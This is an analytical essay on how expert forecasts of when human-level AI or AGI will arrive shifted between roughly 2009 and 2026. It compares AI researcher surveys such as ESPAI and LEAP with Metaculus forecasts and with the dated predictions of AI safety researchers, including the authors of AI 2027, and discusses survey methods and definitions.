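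The panel's summary gives no date for human-level AI, so a panellist could have agreed with it while expecting human-level AI in 2050, or even 2035. Members thought it worth studying how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely one was. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described the long-term research programme of that name as an outgrowth of the panel.

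About five years after the meeting, Bart Selman recalled in the lecture slides *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By then, he added, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their attitude, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Although this is a later recollection, it agrees with the original summary, which Selman helped write.

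In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) rejected the dates themselves. Aaronson worked on quantum computing, but he had studied under Selman at Cornell and programmed the university's robot football team. Responding to Kurzweil's prediction of a Singularity around 2045, he wrote that he was not convinced it would come even by 2300. If forced to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". His main reason was that researchers would first have to answer far easier questions, and they could not yet do so. People in his own field learn that they can state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it, and that nobody can then usefully estimate how far away the answer is.

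Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge. The problem will feel very hard to someone who does not know how to build AI, and they can easily mistake that feeling for evidence that the solution is far away. He argued that powered flight looked fifty years off or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five years away. This argument weakens a confident forecast of 2030 as much as a confident forecast of centuries. Yudkowsky accepted this, saying that the steady improvement of computer chips was no guide to when AI would arrive.

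Aaronson mocked the "Singulatarian religion", but he thought its ideas deserved a reply and saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to them. He was one blogger from a neighbouring field, so his views can't be taken as those of AI researchers in general. But his post shows that a well-informed computer scientist could call the 2045 date centuries too early without expecting to look foolish.

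The wording of the 2012 questionnaire is a more direct sign of how AI researchers felt about the subject. Müller and Bostrom left out the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these would have linked their poll to particular groups or opinions. They also avoided "human-level intelligence", which in their experience generated resistance. They wanted as many replies as possible and evidently believed that the usual terms would reduce the number.

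### What the founders remember

The most vivid accounts of hostility date from long afterward. In an interview that Fortune (2025) quoted, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was impossible to overstate how "nonmainstream" AGI had been in 2014, and that people had been afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind gave a milder account. Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) reported that even his professors had doubted his passion for AI, especially his plan to pursue it in a company.

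Founders of successful companies have an obvious reason to remember themselves as outcasts. Neither of these stories is about a predicted date for AGI, and the professors' doubts seem to have been partly about leaving academia.

Shane Legg's recollection comes much closer to supporting the claim that early dates shocked AI researchers. Legg had given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, had both thought he was "pretty crazy". By the time of the interview, both expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. Legg also said that many people he talked to about AGI found the subject "completely bonkers". He is reporting other people's opinions, but his account is more credible because he named two living colleagues who could have contradicted him.

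It is also compatible with the poll. The straight-line method implies that a typical most-cited author put the chance of HLMI by 2028 at about 16%. Someone with that estimate may well find it crazy to put the chance at 50%, while agreeing that HLMI by then is possible.

### Similar dates, different consequences

Attendees of the AGI conferences and the most-cited authors differed by ten years on when HLMI would arrive, but the widest differences in the poll concerned what would happen afterwards. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% among the AGI attendees and 50% among the most-cited authors. When asked for the chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad, defined as an existential catastrophe, the AGI attendees gave 24% on average and the most-cited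 authors 8%.

AGI was a disreputable subject even though many researchers gave dates around 2050, largely because the public discussion linked it with Kurzweil's promises of eternal life and the Singularity Institute's warnings of extinction. An AI researcher could think the date reasonable and the rest absurd. Most also worked on narrow problems, so a date forty years away did not affect what they did next.

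Kruel's interviewees tended to react the same way. AI Impacts reproduces the answer that Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, gave when asked for the probability that badly designed AI would cause human extinction, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, was much friendlier to LessWrong and called its goals extremely important. He gave a 10% chance that AI would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. The typical Oxford attendee had given almost exactly the same forecast for human-level AI. Nilsson put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity this century at 0.01%.

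## How AI researchers' dates moved from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 the research project AI Impacts began a much larger poll of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and has since repeated it three times. The organisers write to every author they can reach from leading AI conferences and journals. They pay people to reply and keep the invitation vague, mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. These steps remove much of the selection effect in the polls of 2009 to 2013, where many respondents had travelled to a meeting about AGI. The questions have also stayed almost the same, so the waves are easier to compare.

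ESPAI defines HLMI as unaided machines that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to judge whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom had set a lower bar, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human. The most-cited authors in their poll gave a date of 2050, and the first ESPAI gave 2061, but because the definitions differ, the later date doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic between the two surveys.

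*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the dates from the first three survey waves. AI Impacts published the fourth wave in September 2026, and a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results.

| Wave | When researchers answered | Respondents | Year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
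| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

A parallel question about automating every occupation produced much later dates in all four waves, 2098 in the latest.

### How the organisers arrive at one date

Each date in the table is the year by which respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, not a median year in the sense used for the earlier polls. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's date would be 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

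Other reasonable methods give slightly different dates. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. This is also why sources give different dates for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts originally published 2059, and some writers, including Portfolio's, still use it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to the preprint of their paper that small changes to their code and better data cleaning moved the result to 2060.

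The form of the question matters far more. The organisers give half of the respondents fixed probabilities and ask for years, and give the other half fixed years and ask for probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, and the second group put it at 2057. The published 2047 combines the two. Every wave used both forms, so this gap can't explain why the date moved, but it is a good reason not to treat 2047 as a precise measure of what researchers believed.

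### Almost no movement before 2022

The combined date moved by one year between the first two waves. A median drifts later as uneventful years pass, so the date stayed near 2060 only because there was some encouraging news about AI progress, though not much.

There had been plenty of progress. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and simple code on request. The other famous result of the period was the victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, about two months before the first ESPAI opened. Respondents already knew about that victory when they gave the answers that produced the 2061 date, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that researchers were indifferent to progress.

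A survey from the middle of the period also found little change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent in late 2019 to 2,652 authors identified from two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 524 (20%) responded, and 289 responses were used for the question about human-level AI. The combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2060. Zhang and colleagues' averaging method gave 2058 instead of 2061 for the 2016 survey, and they found no significant difference between the 2016 and 2019 respondents.

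However, Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition. They asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That should be easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so the 2019 respondents may have been slightly more pessimistic than the matching dates suggest, though respondents may not pay such close attention to definitions.

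To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the original question to the 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and 49 of them could be matched with their earlier answers. In 2016 these 49 people had together given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. A little over three years later, their date was 2076.

The 14-year shift is about as large as the well-known 2023 shift, in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant. With only 49 researchers, a few changed answers could have produced it. Still, unlike the other surveys of this period, this one recorded the same people's forecasts in both 2016 and 2019. If progress between those years had persuaded researchers that HLMI was much closer, their date would probably have moved earlier, and there is no sign that it did.

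The 2019 respondents did expect some achievements sooner. In 2016 researchers had given AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 the date was 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought that progress in language models might explain the change. If so, researchers noticed rapid improvement in one area without bringing forward their date for human-level AI.

Grace and colleagues compare dates from the later ESPAI waves with those from 2016 for 18 tasks. The dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. These changes are a poor guide to whether researchers had become more pessimistic, because the organisers kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought AI could already do it. A respondent who hasn't heard that AI can do a task will give a future year for it, and that year will tend to be later each time the survey is repeated.

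### Thirteen years in about fourteen months

The date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and other companies released rival systems. Two open letters made the dangers of AI a public issue, and governments began to discuss regulation. The survey can't separate the effect of using the new systems from the effect of reading about them.

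The change was too large to be an accident of sampling. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the wait for HLMI had shortened significantly (p = 0.0001). They had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, which might have brought in people with different views, but authors from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. Respondents given fixed years, the form of question that produces later dates, still gave 2057, earlier than the combined date from 2022.

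The early end of the forecast moved much less in 2023 than the later part. The combined curve reached 10% in 2029 in the 2022 survey and in 2027 in the 2023 survey. So in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, AI researchers as a group already gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything within seven years.

Dates for individual tasks also moved less than the date for HLMI. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were already expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to move than that of a milestone 38 years away.

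Researchers' accounts of progress in their own areas are mixed. The ESPAI organisers asked a version of Hanson's question: how far had the respondent's area come since they joined it? At a constant pace, the median answer in 2023 implied a wait of 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI. But the share who said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If the shift had come mainly from people seeing their own work speed up, this share should have risen more sharply. However, the median respondent in 2023 had spent only five years in their area, and many were too new to have seen much of its earlier pace.

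Researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their expectations about what would follow it barely changed, and they did not adopt the AGI enthusiasts' view of its consequences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that in 2016 the median respondent saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Respondents gave the same figures in 2022 and 2023. The estimated chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI rose only from 50% to 60%.

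### The 2024 wave

The next wave, in December 2024, again came about fourteen months after the previous one. It put the date another five years earlier, at 2042, which showed that the 2023 jump was not a brief reaction to ChatGPT. Over the three waves, the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 and then to 18. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the result in its subtitle as "sooner than we thought".

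The organisers had sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. Removing people they had invited by mistake left 1,580. According to Portfolio, they think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues where the survey finds names. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner, the date for the whole profession would be earlier than 2042.

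There is some evidence that people at AI companies expect powerful AI sooner than others do, though it covers only one company and concerns specific capabilities rather than AGI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Not all of these staff are researchers, and people who think AI will be powerful soon are more likely to want to work at Anthropic.

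The results took so long to appear that people were still citing 2047 for most of 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report for American policymakers, cited it as the finding of the most recent large survey, although the opinions behind it were by then more than two years old. Even the opinions behind the 2042 date were nearly two years old by the end of 2026, and there is no later ESPAI wave.

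### The expert panel of 2026

A more recent date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a standing group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

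Experts and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. They also estimated the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% and 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

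| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This is only an approximation, since it combines the median answers to two separate questions. Still, quoting 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not places the experts' forecast about seven years too early.

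A forecast of when a majority will agree that AGI exists may also be later than a forecast of AGI itself, because panellists could spend years arguing about whether a system qualifies. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented answers to an earlier question of this kind.

The 2042 and 2050 dates come from different groups answering different questions, so the LEAP result doesn't show that AI researchers moved their date back. LEAP's experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, and the organisers chose them for their expertise instead of inviting everyone who had published at certain conferences. The definitions also differ. LEAP leaves out physical work, which should make its milestone easier to reach, but its question depends on a majority's agreement, which should make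 it harder.

LEAP is more useful for seeing whether the same people change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. These forecasts are of impact rather than dates, but they suggest that participants gradually raised their expectations in a year when AI was improving quickly.

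AI was already progressing faster than some of the panel's short-term forecasts implied. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Length here means the time a human expert would need. When the wave opened, AI could complete tasks of up to about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by December had happened by early May.

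In October, Todd (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI experts had forecast progress more accurately than superforecasters had, but both groups had underestimated how fast it would be.

### Doubts about methods and early dates together

Doubts like Yann LeCun's about scaling up language models may reveal little about when researchers expect AGI, as a small poll from October 2026 shows. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes Cybernews's online survey of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Of these, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

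Yet 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Together, these groups made up 68 of the 103 respondents, or about two thirds. Since 54 respondents said a breakthrough was necessary, at least 19 must have held that view while also expecting AGI by 2031 or believing it already existed.

Cybernews defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This is much less demanding than ESPAI's "every task", so the result should not be treated as the next point in the series after 2042. The sample is also tiny, and people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more willing to take part.

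### How surprising an early date is now

A 2026 prediction of AGI in the early 2030s is earlier than the forecasts in the large surveys, but not far outside the range of professional opinion. By the same rough straight-line method used for the earlier polls, the combined ESPAI forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2033 at about 15% in the 2022 wave and about 22% in the 2023 wave. The most-cited authors' answers in 2013 had implied 24%, for an easier milestone. On this measure, researchers considered the early 2030s possible but unlikely throughout the decade. A median of 2032 given in December 2024 would still have been ten years earlier than the combined date.

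In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Only 10% said a lot, while 46% said a moderate amount and 44% said not much. Their forecasts varied widely, so many probably had a poor idea of what the typical researcher believed.

The share of people who rule out AGI seems to have fallen sharply, although the polls are very different. At Dartmouth in 2006, 41% of voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the 2026 Cybernews poll, 4 out of 103 people (about 4%) said that AGI was impossible.

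## How the dates of AI safety researchers and forecasters moved from 2012 to 2026

From about 2014, the small existential-risk circle grew into a wider field of AI safety researchers. Much of their funding came from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, wrote the long 2016 post that Toner mentions. His claim of at least a 10% chance by 2036 was about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

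Karnofsky's claim was cautious by the standards of the 2011 Oxford conference. The straight-line method puts the attendees' estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 25%. The comparison is inexact because Karnofsky gave a minimum, so his best guess may have been higher, and because AI could transform the world without matching people at everything.

### The mid-2010s

Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of the Singularity Institute, had reviewed the evidence for the foundation a few months earlier. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), he concluded that people knew very little. His 70% range for high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years away, and he thought that if he forgot this answer and was asked again, he might just as easily say 15 to 90. He gave no median, but the geometric mean of 10 and 120 years is about 35, so a fair guess at his median is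 2050, the same as the Oxford median.

Muehlhauser also estimated by eye, from a chart of published forecasts, that the median date had moved about one year later with every calendar year. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date seems rash without a clear path to the technology and a later one seems overconfident. If he was right, many of the dates around 2050 contained little information about when AGI would arrive.

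The dates forecast in the mid-2010s therefore seem no earlier than those forecast in 2010, and a few individual forecasts from the following years are later. In 2021 Karnofsky still gave a little over a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. His median was ten years later than the Oxford median, though for a different milestone.

### Two forecasters who kept a record

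Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, have reconstructed their past forecasts. The table gives their median years for AGI, meaning AI that matches top human experts. Most of the dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
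| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| End of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The first two dates for Kokotajlo are guesses at his median, based on what his percentages seem to imply. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match humans by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The event he was forecasting also varied. When he first gave 2030, in November 2020, he was forecasting the "point of no return", after which it would be too late to change how AI turned out, and that could come before AGI.

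In 2018, a man who became famous for predicting that AGI would come early apparently still expected it later than the typical Oxford attendee did. In 2020, the year of GPT-3, his median date moved about twenty years earlier, while AI researchers' combined date hardly moved until after ChatGPT.

Lifland changed his mind later and more gradually. In 2021 his forecast was close to Karnofsky's, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. In July 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 after AI did far better than he and other forecasters had expected on a test of mathematics problems and a test of academic knowledge. By January 2024 his median was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but suggests GPT-4 and perhaps a revision by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He then moved it three years earlier, at least partly because he was spending a lot of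 time around people with shorter timelines. Few forecasters admit to this kind of influence, and it is a reason not to treat every move to an earlier date as a response to new technology.

### The Metaculus forecast

A much larger group has been answering one question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a single software system that can pass four tests. The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test. According to a copy of the rules on the prediction market Manifold, the judges in this test can send text, images and audio and try to expose the system as a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car, answer questions across dozens of academic subjects, and solve programming problems of the kind companies set in job interviews.

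An AI could meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most jobs, or it could do nearly all office work and fail the model car test. The forecast is useful mainly because its criteria have stayed the same.

| When | Median date |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | 2055 |
| January 2025 | July 2031 |
| June 2025 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 |

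By far the largest change came in the first three years, when the forecast date moved about 24 years earlier. Since then, it has stayed within two and a half years of 2031. The March 2026 figure comes from a copy of the Metaculus page saved by the Longterm Wiki, and the last figure comes directly from Metaculus.

The late end of the Metaculus forecast has moved more than the early end. When 1,741 people had answered, the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041. In the latest reading it runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Forecasters now think AGI is less likely to arrive after 2036, but they have not become more confident that it will arrive before 2028. Only about a hundred people joined between March 2026 and the latest reading, bringing the total to about 1,900. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so these newcomers may have had a disproportionate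 effect, but many earlier forecasters probably changed their answers too.

Metaculus has a separate question, with easier tests, about when a "weakly general" AI will arrive, and forecasters expect one in September 2027. "The Metaculus date for AGI" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the question.

### Earlier, later and earlier again

Late in 2024 OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were so much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming that many people expected AGI within a few years. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that even Demis Hassabis, normally one of the more cautious company heads, thought AGI was probably three to five years away. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and drew a very large audience.

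The mood changed in the second half of 2025. AI companies had hoped that training on problems with checkable answers would make models better at everything else, but models that had improved at algebra still couldn't reliably book a flight. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think. Wiblin attributed over two thirds of it to this and argued that companies could not repeat the gain because the world did not have enough chips. Models also had trouble learning on the job, so they did not improve over their first months as a new employee would. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the Metaculus date slipped by about two and a half years. Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved to later dates in 2025, while Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one.

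Some of the change came from corrections to a forecasting model and had little to do with AI itself. *AI 2027* used a mathematical model of how AI would speed up AI research that at first left out how improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Wiblin reports that adding this moved the forecasters' dates one to two years later. Lifland also moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because he corrected errors in the model.

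Newspapers made the revision look larger than it was. In April 2025, AI 2027's authors had considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI. Several newspapers compared that year with the authors' later medians, and the AI Futures Project complained about the comparison. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030.

By then opinion was already shifting back toward earlier dates. Programmers who tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 found that they could leave it to complete large projects alone. In July Wiblin followed his episode on why people expected AGI later with a second, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), on why they now expected it sooner. He partly withdrew the earlier argument about thinking time, which had been one of the main reasons for the later dates of 2025. He said that models were thinking for longer mainly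 because people were giving them bigger tasks. An analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research had also found that the cost of each successfully completed task stayed at about 3% of what a human would charge.

Wiblin's own forecast moved earlier by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar change, with the estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028 rising from about 15% to just under 30%. This milestone covers only AI research, so it could come well before AGI.

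These swings nearly cancelled out over the two years. The latest Metaculus date, November 2030, is only eight months earlier than the one from January 2025. But the wait shrank from six and a half years to about four, so forecasters must have found the news encouraging on balance.

### What the AI Futures Project revised

People often quote the AI Futures Project's dates without saying which milestone they refer to. The project's model is built around the Automated Coder, a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI, a harder target, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

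They gave several reasons. The length of the software tasks that AI could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who were still predicting early automation.

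In August they added a method that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies work twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, this is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

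The forecast date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which is hard to measure. Employees at Anthropic reported a typical speed-up of about four times, but people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. One METR study found a speed-up of as little as 4%. Starting from 4%, the same calculation gives 44 months, or spring 2030. Kokotajlo was nonetheless struck that his estimates based on task length, speed-up and company revenue all gave nearly the same date.

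The August medians were slightly earlier than those from April, but the AI Futures Project also changed what it was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Previously, its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for such a delay. AGI could therefore arrive years after these dates without proving the forecasts wrong, if governments or companies slow AI development.

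In November a report by METR staff working inside Anthropic led many people to move their dates again. The AI Futures Project was among them, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI. Mowshowitz put the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and thought the project's estimate was too high. He welcomed the earlier dates but thought people should have adopted them months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along.

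### The summit of February 2026

The closest modern equivalent of the Oxford survey took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. As in ESPAI, automation only had to be feasible, whether or not it had been adopted.

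| Year for a 50% chance | Oxford, 2011 | Summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest answer | 2030 | 2027 |
| First quartile | 2040 | 2031 |
| Median | 2050 | 2033 |
| Third quartile | 2080 | 2036 |
| Latest answer | 3050 | 2045 |

The median date moved 17 years earlier, from 39 years away to seven. Even the latest date given at the summit would have been in the earlier half of the answers at Oxford. A forecast of 2032 was unusually early in 2011 but ordinary by the time of the summit.

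As with Metaculus, the earliest forecasts changed least. The earliest answers from Oxford and the summit are three years apart, while the third quartiles are 44 years apart. The summit's median year for a 25% chance was 2030, and a straight line through the Oxford medians puts 25% at about 2036. The date by which a cautious person would want to be prepared therefore moved about six years, compared with 17 years for the headline figure.

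The definitions differ, which probably makes the change look smaller than it was. The Oxford question was about cognitive tasks, but the summit question also covered physical work, which more than 10% of jobs in 2025 required. Several people at the summit said that robotics made their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. The samples differ too. The Oxford attendees came from many fields, while critics of the summit survey objected that its organisers had invited too many people who already agreed with one another.

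AI researchers' dates moved by a similar amount, from 2061 in the 2016 ESPAI to 2042 in the 2024 wave. The two groups have not obviously converged. Both started at 2050, if the Oxford attendees represent safety researchers and the most-cited authors represent AI researchers, but in the latest surveys safety researchers' date is about nine years earlier. Some of this gap must come from ESPAI's stricter definition, and some from the fourteen months between the two surveys. Still, there is little sign that safety researchers held early dates all along and AI researchers have been catching up.

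### Those who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil remains one of the best-known people with later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, which is later than at least three quarters of the answers at the summit. In 2025 his median for automating remote work alone was 2045, so his forecast also became at least five years earlier.

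Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. On Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026, the chance of something similar by the end of 2028 was 27%. Their medians were about ten years apart, but they gave similar odds that AI would surpass every expert within three years.

Other people spread their forecasts just as widely. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI in *My AI Opinions* (2026) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Few people in the field accept the earliest dates. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%.

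Kokotajlo and Lifland are close colleagues who work on the same model with the same data, yet in April 2026 their medians for AGI were about four years apart. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed part of the gap to intuition. Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in programming agents was leading to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it was slower. They also disagreed about how quickly AI would learn to choose promising research questions. Changing only this estimate in Kokotajlo's settings to match Lifland's lengthened the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

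Wiblin's dates are fairly early, but he thinks the process could last until the mid-2030s. Automating AI research might only double its pace if experiments have to wait for computing power. By about 2030, the AI industry will be using so many of the world's chips that it can no longer grow by taking them from other industries. If AGI has not arrived by then, progress may slow and the wait could be much longer.

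Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gave no date for AGI but disputed the evidence for early dates. It compared forecasts of the tasks AI would be able to complete with data on how people at OpenAI and Google were using AI. Real work was messier than the tests, and AI could handle only much shorter tasks in it. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

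## The view that new evidence explains most of the change

The simplest explanation for the earlier dates is that AI systems did things people had expected to see only decades later, if ever. Surveys seldom record forecasters' reasons, so the best support for this view comes from individuals who explained why they changed their minds.

### How a result changes a date

Many people who expected AGI to take a long time thought it needed ideas nobody had thought of yet. On that view, the wait is roughly the number of missing ideas multiplied by the time it takes to find each one.

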